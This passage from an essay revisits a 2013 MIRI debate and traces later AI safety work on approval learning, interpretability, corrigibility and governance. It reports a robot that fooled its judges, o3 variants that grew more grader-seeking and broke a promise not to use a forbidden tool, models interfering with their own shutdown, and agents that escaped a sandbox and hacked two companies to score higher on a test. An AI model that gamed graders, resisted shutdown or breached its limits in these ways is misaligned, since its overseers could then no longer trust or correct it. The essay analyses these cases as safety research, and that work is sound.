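Steinhardt argued that an AI would need such categories to predict what people will do. Yudkowsky said it would instead need a category of things people agree with, which would include all the ways to fool them. If the AI's concept left out the effects of misleading wording, it would predict people's approval badly and revise the concept when its predictions failed. Steinhardt replied that a good predictor would separate the reasons for agreement, because reasoning with someone, appealing to their emotions and interfering with their brain work quite differently. The person's "actual desires" would be one of perhaps a thousand such concepts, though the AI might not treat it as special.

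Yudkowsky doubted even this. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and he would want to know what someone's preferences would be without that bias. He argued that an AI that only wanted to manipulate the person would have no reason to ask, because it would need to predict how the person behaves with the bias. Amodei thought the difference between a fulfilled life and a crack addict's life might show up over a longer period, and that an AI dealing with people for years would need to know it. They dropped the subject without agreeing.

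Steinhardt conceded that nothing would connect these concepts to the AI's actions. So even on his view, someone had to find the right concept among the thousand and make the AI act on it.

### Learning from approval

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a 2017 paper Amodei co-wrote, was an attempt to make that connection. People chose between pairs of video clips, one network learned to predict their choices, and another trained to score well on those predictions. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula. But the researchers also reported that a robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping, and the human judges approved. This behavior fell into the category Yudkowsky had described, things people say yes to, which includes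 things that fool them.

Language models reopened the argument. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI more optimistic. He said that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to be unable to understand human values. But its researchers had also described it as hard to write a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI presented Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers when asked whether an outcome was good. Barnett thought this came close to the function MIRI had wanted, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

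Yudkowsky replied that he had always separated what an AI can predict from what it prefers. He said the difficulty was getting human values into its preferences, and that the complexity of those values made this more delicate. Another reply was that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. The comparison is unfair to Barnett, because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model's knowledge can be part of the AI that makes the decision. A better objection from the same discussion was that as a model learns more about the world, every goal becomes easier to specify, including the wrong ones. The outcome then depends on whether training finds the right goal more easily than the wrong ones.

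Yudkowsky's remark about the smiling-face AI in the 2013 transcript supports him, as does his estimate that only 10 per cent of the work on Friendly AI lay in the "meta-utility function", the rule by which an AI would work out its goal from evidence about people. The other 90 per cent lay in building the rest of the AI so that this rule kept working as the AI improved itself. But he also said that a predictor would have no natural category for what people want, and Barnett was right to ask for a change of mind on that point. A network that predicts what people write has to follow their arguments about cases like Schiavo's, and it learns the concepts they use. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, whom Barnett quotes, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early.

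Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI directly tested the remaining point, the connection to action. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, in which a grader rewarded successful answers and there was no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style, and the other copy learned the reverse. If the model follows the grader, each copy will tend to write in the style it learned that graders reward. The difference in how often the two copies use a given style measures how strongly the model follows the grader.

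The difference grew over the course of training, while the model's preference between the other authorities stayed close to zero. The same happened with honesty in a test where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. What the model believed the grader rewarded had much more influence on whether it kept its promise in a late version than in an early one. In another test, when someone asked a late version for a random odd number, next to a stray note indicating that a grader was rewarding even ones, it answered 4.

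Because the run left out safety training, these figures do not describe the models that customers use. They do show that each side in 2013 was partly right. The model could distinguish what its developers wanted from what the grader rewarded, as Steinhardt had expected of a good predictor. But training then made it act increasingly on what the grader rewarded. If a model behaves well only because it expects a grade, that gives little assurance about what it will do when nobody is grading.

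### Transparency

One remedy would be transparency, meaning the ability to look inside the AI and see what it is aiming at. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this the "linchpin" of the whole debate. Karnofsky divided the question into how hard transparency would be and how much people would want it anyway.

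On the second point, Yudkowsky thought that researchers first look for an algorithm that works, then try to understand it if that isn't too difficult, and use it either way. He cited a chapter on machine ethics he had worked on with Nick Bostrom. For a realistic example, they had imagined a bank whose opaque loan program turned down black applicants because it had picked up on something correlated with race, even though its designers had barred it from using race. Something very similar later happened. Amodei was not surprised by this, but he thought researchers had come to care more about transparency over the previous 20 years, and asked whether they would need to care twice as much or a hundred times as much. Yudkowsky said that effort alone would not be enough unless AI turned out to be easy to understand.

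Steinhardt questioned whether anyone needed to read an AI's concepts when they could ask it what the world would look like in 20 years. Yudkowsky imagined the AI answering that nano-machines would have consumed the earth, then giving a 20-page explanation when people asked why. He feared that every attempt at transparency would have to go through "some goal oriented process" in the AI itself.

Amodei's company later put much effort into the problem. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that opacity keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses, and can rule it out altogether in mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. So there was a commercial reason to want transparency in mortgage lending, the business Yudkowsky had used as his example of indifference to it. Amodei hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably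 detect most problems in a model.

By the end of 2026, Anthropic's interpretability researchers had narrowed their aims, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. They used to try to explain completely how a network works by breaking it down into understandable components. This has proved difficult, and they now concentrate on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. They have had more success with tools that translate a network's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

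For a few years developers also had an easier method, which nobody mentioned in 2013. Many language models write out their reasoning in English before they answer, and people or other programs can read it. But the model itself produces this text, which is close to the arrangement Yudkowsky feared. The method is also getting less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Karnofsky's second question now has a fairly clear answer, since people wanted transparency enough to employ whole teams to work on it. On his first question, Yudkowsky has so far been closer to the truth than Amodei.

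### The shutdown button

Near the end of the transcript, Yudkowsky proposed a problem that sounds much easier than Friendly AI. He asked for an agent that pursues a goal, can modify itself, and has no incentive to remove its shutdown button. Steinhardt was inclined to think that known techniques would solve it. He suggested taking any program and adding the condition that it must stop within 1,000 operations whenever a certain input is 1. Yudkowsky answered that this was a property of the machine the AI runs on, and that a capable AI would build itself another machine without that property.

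He illustrated the difficulty with an imagined AI whose goal is to stack red blocks as high as possible. It would stack 10 blocks if it kept running and only 2 if someone shut it down now, and putting a hand over the button would take as long as stacking one block.

| | Nobody reaches for the button | Somebody reaches for the button |
|---|---|---|
| The AI leaves the button alone | 10 blocks | 2 blocks |
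| The AI blocks the button | 9 blocks | 9 blocks |

If the AI sees a hand coming, blocking the button gets it a stack of 9 blocks instead of 2. If it is unsure, it does better by blocking whenever it thinks the chance of a press is above one in eight. Steinhardt then suggested that the AI should build the highest stack it can, but always stop when someone presses the button. This rule doesn't change the numbers in the table, because an AI that blocks the button prevents any press and so never breaks the rule. Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI would put its hand in the way, and Steinhardt agreed that it would. He thought the hard version of the problem depended on other problems that researchers should solve first, such as how an AI can reason about a world that includes itself.

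Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong addressed this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), whose title is their word for an AI's willingness to let its makers correct it. An obvious solution is to compensate the AI for being shut down. In the example, a bonus worth 8 blocks raises the value of a shutdown to 10, the same as carrying on, so the AI no longer gains by blocking it. With a bonus of 5, a shutdown is worth only 7, and the AI still prefers the 9 it gets by blocking. With a bonus of 9, the AI would rather be shut down than carry on, and might try to get someone to press the button. The paper examines ways to calculate the compensation automatically, so that the AI is always indifferent. But an indifferent AI has no reason to maintain the button. If a wire comes loose and the AI would lose half a block by mending it, it leaves the wire broken. It also has no reason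 to put a working button into any successor it builds. The paper concludes that no known proposal meets all the requirements.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is closer to the problem Steinhardt had said he was more excited about, in which an AI has to find out what its goal is. It analyses a robot that is unsure what its user wants. Suppose the robot thinks the 8 further blocks are equally likely to be worth 8 or −8 to the user. If it blocks the button and carries on, it can expect 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. If it leaves the button alone, and the user presses it only when the blocks would do harm, it can expect the average of 10 and 2, which is 6. So it has a reason of its own to allow the shutdown. MIRI objected that the robot loses this reason as it learns, and goes back to blocking the button once it is certain what the user wants or thinks the user is likely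 to press it by mistake.

More recent proposals change what the AI has preferences about. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has suggested training agents to have no preference about when they are shut down, while still preferring more blocks to fewer for any given shutdown time. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that much of AI systems' safety will depend on their refusing certain actions, whatever the results, and much less on their sharing people's long-term aims. In the example, such an AI would not block the button even to gain 7 more blocks. This is similar to Steinhardt's rule but applies to the act of blocking.

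The AI would still have to recognise everything that counts as blocking shutdown, including hiding the button or talking the user out of pressing it. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought that the absence of manipulation was an unnatural category. Steinhardt wanted to start from a list of things the AI was allowed to do, and Amodei wanted to stop it from including people's reactions in its plans. Language models have weakened Yudkowsky's objection, because they can usually recognise manipulation when someone describes it to them. But a model that recognises manipulation may still engage in it, and in some tests current models have interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task. No one has found a way to guarantee that a highly capable agent won't interfere with the button.

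## Whether to start early or wait for better tools and more people

Late in the 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky said he probably expected Friendly AI to be harder than Karnofsky did. Karnofsky had thought that he was the one who expected it to be harder. In MIRI's transcript, Karnofsky called it an "incredibly hard thing that we shouldn't bother to do" until better AI makes it easier, perhaps by orders of magnitude. He put the odds of success without such AI at "basically zero" and thought the problem might stay almost impossible even with it.

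He accepted that somebody would have to solve the philosophical problems that worried MIRI. But it seemed strange to him to attack them now by pure theory, when later researchers could "poke" a real AI in a laboratory. He made the same argument about people. He thought the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a team Yudkowsky had trained, so it had to become a field like string theory, with many brilliant academics working independently. Muehlhauser called this a common and quite reasonable objection.

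The argument has a gap, because low odds today justify waiting only if today's work doesn't improve the later odds. Suppose a team has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving the problem without the tool and a 1 in 10 chance with it. Preparatory work that raises the later chance from 10 to 11 per cent then adds a hundred times as much to the chance of success as trying to solve the problem now. A lot depends on whether early work carries over to the systems people eventually build.

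Yudkowsky doubted that researchers would have long to experiment on later AI systems. He said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of gradually larger AI disasters, which people could plot on neat charts, but he expected a sudden jump. He also distrusted using AI as a tool, for the same reasons he distrusted a Google Maps AGI. When Steinhardt pointed out that "use humans to supervise the AI" was not yet a concrete plan, Yudkowsky agreed and said that once he had a concrete plan, he could point out how it would kill them.

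He answered the point about string theory by saying he could not see how everyone could know how to build a Friendly AI unless somebody had known, five years earlier, how to build an AGI. He thought most of the work on Friendly AI went into building the AI itself, and that careless developers could use that knowledge too. Karnofsky replied that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed to hold back, often with governments taking control of it.

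Researchers have so far had more time than Yudkowsky feared, and have had several generations of language models to experiment on, none of them superintelligent. His point about shared knowledge has proved more accurate. Learning from human preferences began as safety research, and it also turned language models into products people would pay for.

The laboratory has not been entirely secure either. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused its training in response. Its staff could still study what had gone wrong, as Karnofsky would have hoped, but only because the agents were not capable enough to prevent it.

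Karnofsky's doubts went beyond AI. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), held on 16 January, he said that people had a very bad record of predicting where the world was heading and a very good record of improving it by simply doing good things. He thought that wealth made a society better at handling strange emergencies, and cited MIRI's existence as evidence. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser worried that economic growth might do harm in the case of AI. Many researchers and funders can work in parallel on making AI more capable, but safety research is harder to divide up, so faster growth could leave it further behind. They were much less sure of this than of the intelligence explosion, but if they were right, waiting has a downside.

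Karnofsky nevertheless said that far too little money went toward addressing such risks, and that he would start funding this work even if he had less money than Good Ventures, the foundation GiveWell was advising.

### Finding the researchers

At the October meeting, Yudkowsky complained that people who invented theories of Friendly AI did not then try to break them, as a computer security expert would. His example was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. He said people did not seem to notice that it would kill its user to hold down its own reward button. He remembered going through about ten theories of his own early in his career, finding the flaw in each, and arriving at one that was also bad.

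Karnofsky's explanation was simpler. He thought people did not take the subject seriously enough to think hard about it. He argued that casual visitors to a new subject say stupid things, but get much smarter about it once it gains some credibility. Amodei objected that all of Yudkowsky's examples came from Friendly AI, a field that barely existed. Steinhardt thought Yudkowsky was judging people by whether they agreed with things Yudkowsky considered settled, and advised him to disregard the quality of a newcomer's proposals for at least the first 100 hours. Yudkowsky said he had no theory of why others did badly, and would believe they could do better when he saw it. Karnofsky's explanation now looks right, since finding holes in other people's safety methods has become an ordinary research job.

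They also disagreed about what to offer such people. Amodei thought a plain-English explanation of the problem and why it mattered would be enough. Yudkowsky doubted this and said that testing it would have a downside. He expected to have to solve 80 per cent of a problem before anyone else would do the rest, though for the Löbian obstacle he thought the figure was nearer 50. Steinhardt offered to write such an explanation for the problem of learning an unknown utility function. But he conceded that Yudkowsky's way would attract more people, because it amounted to giving them a nearly finished paper.

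In a conversation with Muehlhauser on 21 January 2014, which MIRI summarised, Steinhardt recommended starting from the failures of existing autonomous systems and imagining a sliding scale of complexity from those systems to the ones of a few decades later. He thought researchers would join if someone showed them a "next core difficulty" on that scale. His main candidate was how to turn an intuitively desirable property into a formal specification that a program can be checked against. Researchers would not have to accept MIRI's views about superintelligence first, and he did not accept all of them himself. He said his choice of problems depended little on whether AI was 20, 50 or 100 years away. A timeline of ten years might have changed it, but he thought AI that soon was very unlikely.

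Muehlhauser liked the approach and had once drafted something similar, but he doubted it would lead all the way to AGI. Engineers can test a self-driving car, switch it off, adjust it and test it again, but he did not think they could do this with an AI that was improving itself. Steinhardt admitted that the easier problems might require a different kind of work from the harder ones.

Muehlhauser also reported that people at MIRI's workshops who treated its problems as interesting logic puzzles could work all day on something very close to the subject without producing anything useful for Friendly AI. The best contributors, he said, kept asking how an AI would use the result. MIRI had turned to mathematics partly because it thought a mathematician could help without caring about AI risk. Within a year, its director had evidence that this was mostly untrue.

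### Two early starts

MIRI continued with the mathematics for several years. One of its best-known results, *Logical Induction* (2016), shows how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI also produced work on decision theory that some philosophers respected.

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed whether this research would help anyone build a safe AI. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for it. He thought a mature version would have about a 20 per cent chance of helping significantly if there were little other safety research, and about a 10 per cent chance given the other research that existed. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Outside computer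 scientists who reviewed MIRI's papers had mostly been unenthusiastic. Methods that learn from human judgement seemed more promising to him. He still wanted some of the work to continue, because hardly anyone else would do it and he might be wrong.

Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser at MIRI, replied that he did not expect anyone to prove an AGI safe line by line. He compared the danger to a small decision in the design of the C language in the early 1970s, about how to mark the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. On this view, basic theory helps designers avoid mistakes that are easy to prevent early and very hard to correct later. The comparison is good, but it holds only if the theorists and the eventual designers are working on the same kind of machine. MIRI's theory describes agents that reason from explicit principles, whereas the machines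 that were eventually built were trained networks. MIRI also began a programme with more engineering in 2017, which Soares said in 2020 had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication before research.

The other early start was much more like Steinhardt's advice to Muehlhauser. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Chris Olah, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané, used a cleaning robot to illustrate five ways a badly designed learning system might cause an accident. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter. If its reward depended on seeing no mess, it might cover its camera. The other three problems were how to supervise the robot when people can check only a little of its work, how to let it experiment without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, and how to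 stop it from applying habits learned in an office to a factory floor. Readers did not need to have heard of an intelligence explosion, and researchers could run experiments on all five problems straight away.

Amodei explained the reasoning a year later in an interview with the blogger jefftk, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). An intelligent system has to predict, act and pursue complex goals, and researchers had put most of their effort into the first two. If AGI arrived while they were still new to specifying goals, they might not have the experience to get it right. He wanted safety work to be worth doing as ordinary machine learning, because experiments would then show whether it was succeeding. When jefftk asked why companies wouldn't do it anyway, he answered that they would do too little, since most of the benefit comes later. He also thought the work was more urgent the sooner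 AGI might arrive. This was close to Karnofsky's idea of a laboratory, except that Amodei thought the systems available in 2016 were already worth experimenting on and saw no reason to wait for better ones.

By then Karnofsky was funding early work through Open Philanthropy. It gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to start a centre for AI safety at Berkeley, and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. It also gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite its strong reservations about MIRI's research, and $3.75 million in 2017.

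The second programme did far better, judged by how much of it carried over. Preference learning has lasted, and AI companies still work on the 2016 problems under much the same names, though they haven't solved them. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies to get a test score, which was a larger-scale version of the robot covering its camera. Yudkowsky could fairly say that this research has mostly been useful on systems that were not very dangerous, but MIRI's mathematics has not made the more dangerous ones safer either.

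AI has also begun to help with safety research, as Karnofsky expected. In 2022 Anthropic trained a model partly by having it criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a list of written principles, with an AI doing much of the judging that people had done before. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE reports, the company said it was using Claude to speed up its safety research. But AI also speeds up the work that safety researchers are trying to keep up with. In the same month OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 had helped to optimise the computers it runs on, and that one of its changes had made them produce text more than 20 per cent faster.

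### Whether people would rally

Even if safety research fell behind, governments might step in once the danger was clear. Karnofsky thought in 2013 that it was "not that hard to get powerful people to back you up" once someone said that a technology had implications for national security. Amodei supported him by saying that NASA took asteroids seriously, that the military research agency DARPA had declined to fund some synthetic biology because of the risks, and that the geneticist George Church had, loosely speaking, written to President Obama and received $100 million.

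Yudkowsky ranked dangers from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought governments could follow the list only as far as viruses, and even then not very well. In the January 2014 conversation, he recalled Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb and said that Obama would not read a modern equivalent, but Karnofsky disagreed.

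In *Will AGI surprise the world?* (2014), Muehlhauser compared Yudkowsky's forecast with his own. Yudkowsky expected most people to see each advance as just another press release, and the same few people to keep worrying about Friendly AI. Muehlhauser expected policymakers to respond once prestigious scientists said AGI might be a few decades away, as they had responded to ozone depletion and global warming. But he thought AGI encouraged arms races, and that leaders would generally know it was coming and still fail to coordinate well enough.

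Yudkowsky developed his view in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students reacted 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky concluded that people who see smoke hold back mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works because everyone learns at once that leaving is acceptable. He predicted that nothing short of an actual AGI would serve as such an alarm for AI. He also argued that experts would not know when AGI was close, citing Wilbur Wright, who thought powered flight was fifty years away two years before he helped to achieve it.

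He gave the same answer to people who wanted to start later. They rarely say what event they are waiting for, and after a year of progress they usually want to wait another year. He advised them to spend a couple of hours every six months working out the best scheme they could for aligning an AGI, and to publish it even if it was bad.

He was wrong about how much attention the risks of AI would get. He had predicted that the heads of major AI groups would still be writing articles against fears of AI when AGI was almost complete. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI acknowledged that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected.

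The attention has grown since then. In July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In November, Amodei also proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

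Effective action has been much slower. According to *Transformer*'s *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator with power to block dangerous models. None has become law. President Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails, but later that month, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

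Some states have gone further. The New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety, which they described as the strongest in the country so far. But they also thought that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and they called on the laboratories to agree on a framework among themselves. Amodei has become less confident too. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

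Muehlhauser's forecast has been the most accurate of these. Karnofsky and Amodei were right that powerful people would listen, but they seem to have expected action to follow more easily than it has. Yudkowsky underestimated how willing those people would be to listen, but his claim that no sign would settle the argument has been right so far, since politicians and AI companies still disagree about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it.

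### Slowing down

In 2013 Muehlhauser mentioned in passing that convincing the whole world to stop building AI would allow people to take the safest and slowest route. A worldwide halt is now a serious proposal, and Karnofsky and Yudkowsky have both taken positions on it. In *We're Not Ready* (October 2023) Karnofsky wrote that he would have the world pause immediately if the decision were his, but that he was less certain about a partial pause. He favoured policies under which a company tests its models for specific dangers and stops if it cannot protect against them, and he now works on Anthropic's policy of this kind. Amodei opposes a general pause.

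Yudkowsky wants an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. In a March 2023 article for *Time*, he wrote that governments should be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike. He and Soares no longer think that people at their present intelligence should try to align a superintelligence. They would rather researchers first found ways to make people smarter, and left the problem to those smarter people. Yudkowsky has come to share Karnofsky's view that the problem is too hard to solve with the means now available, but he would wait for smarter people instead of better AI.
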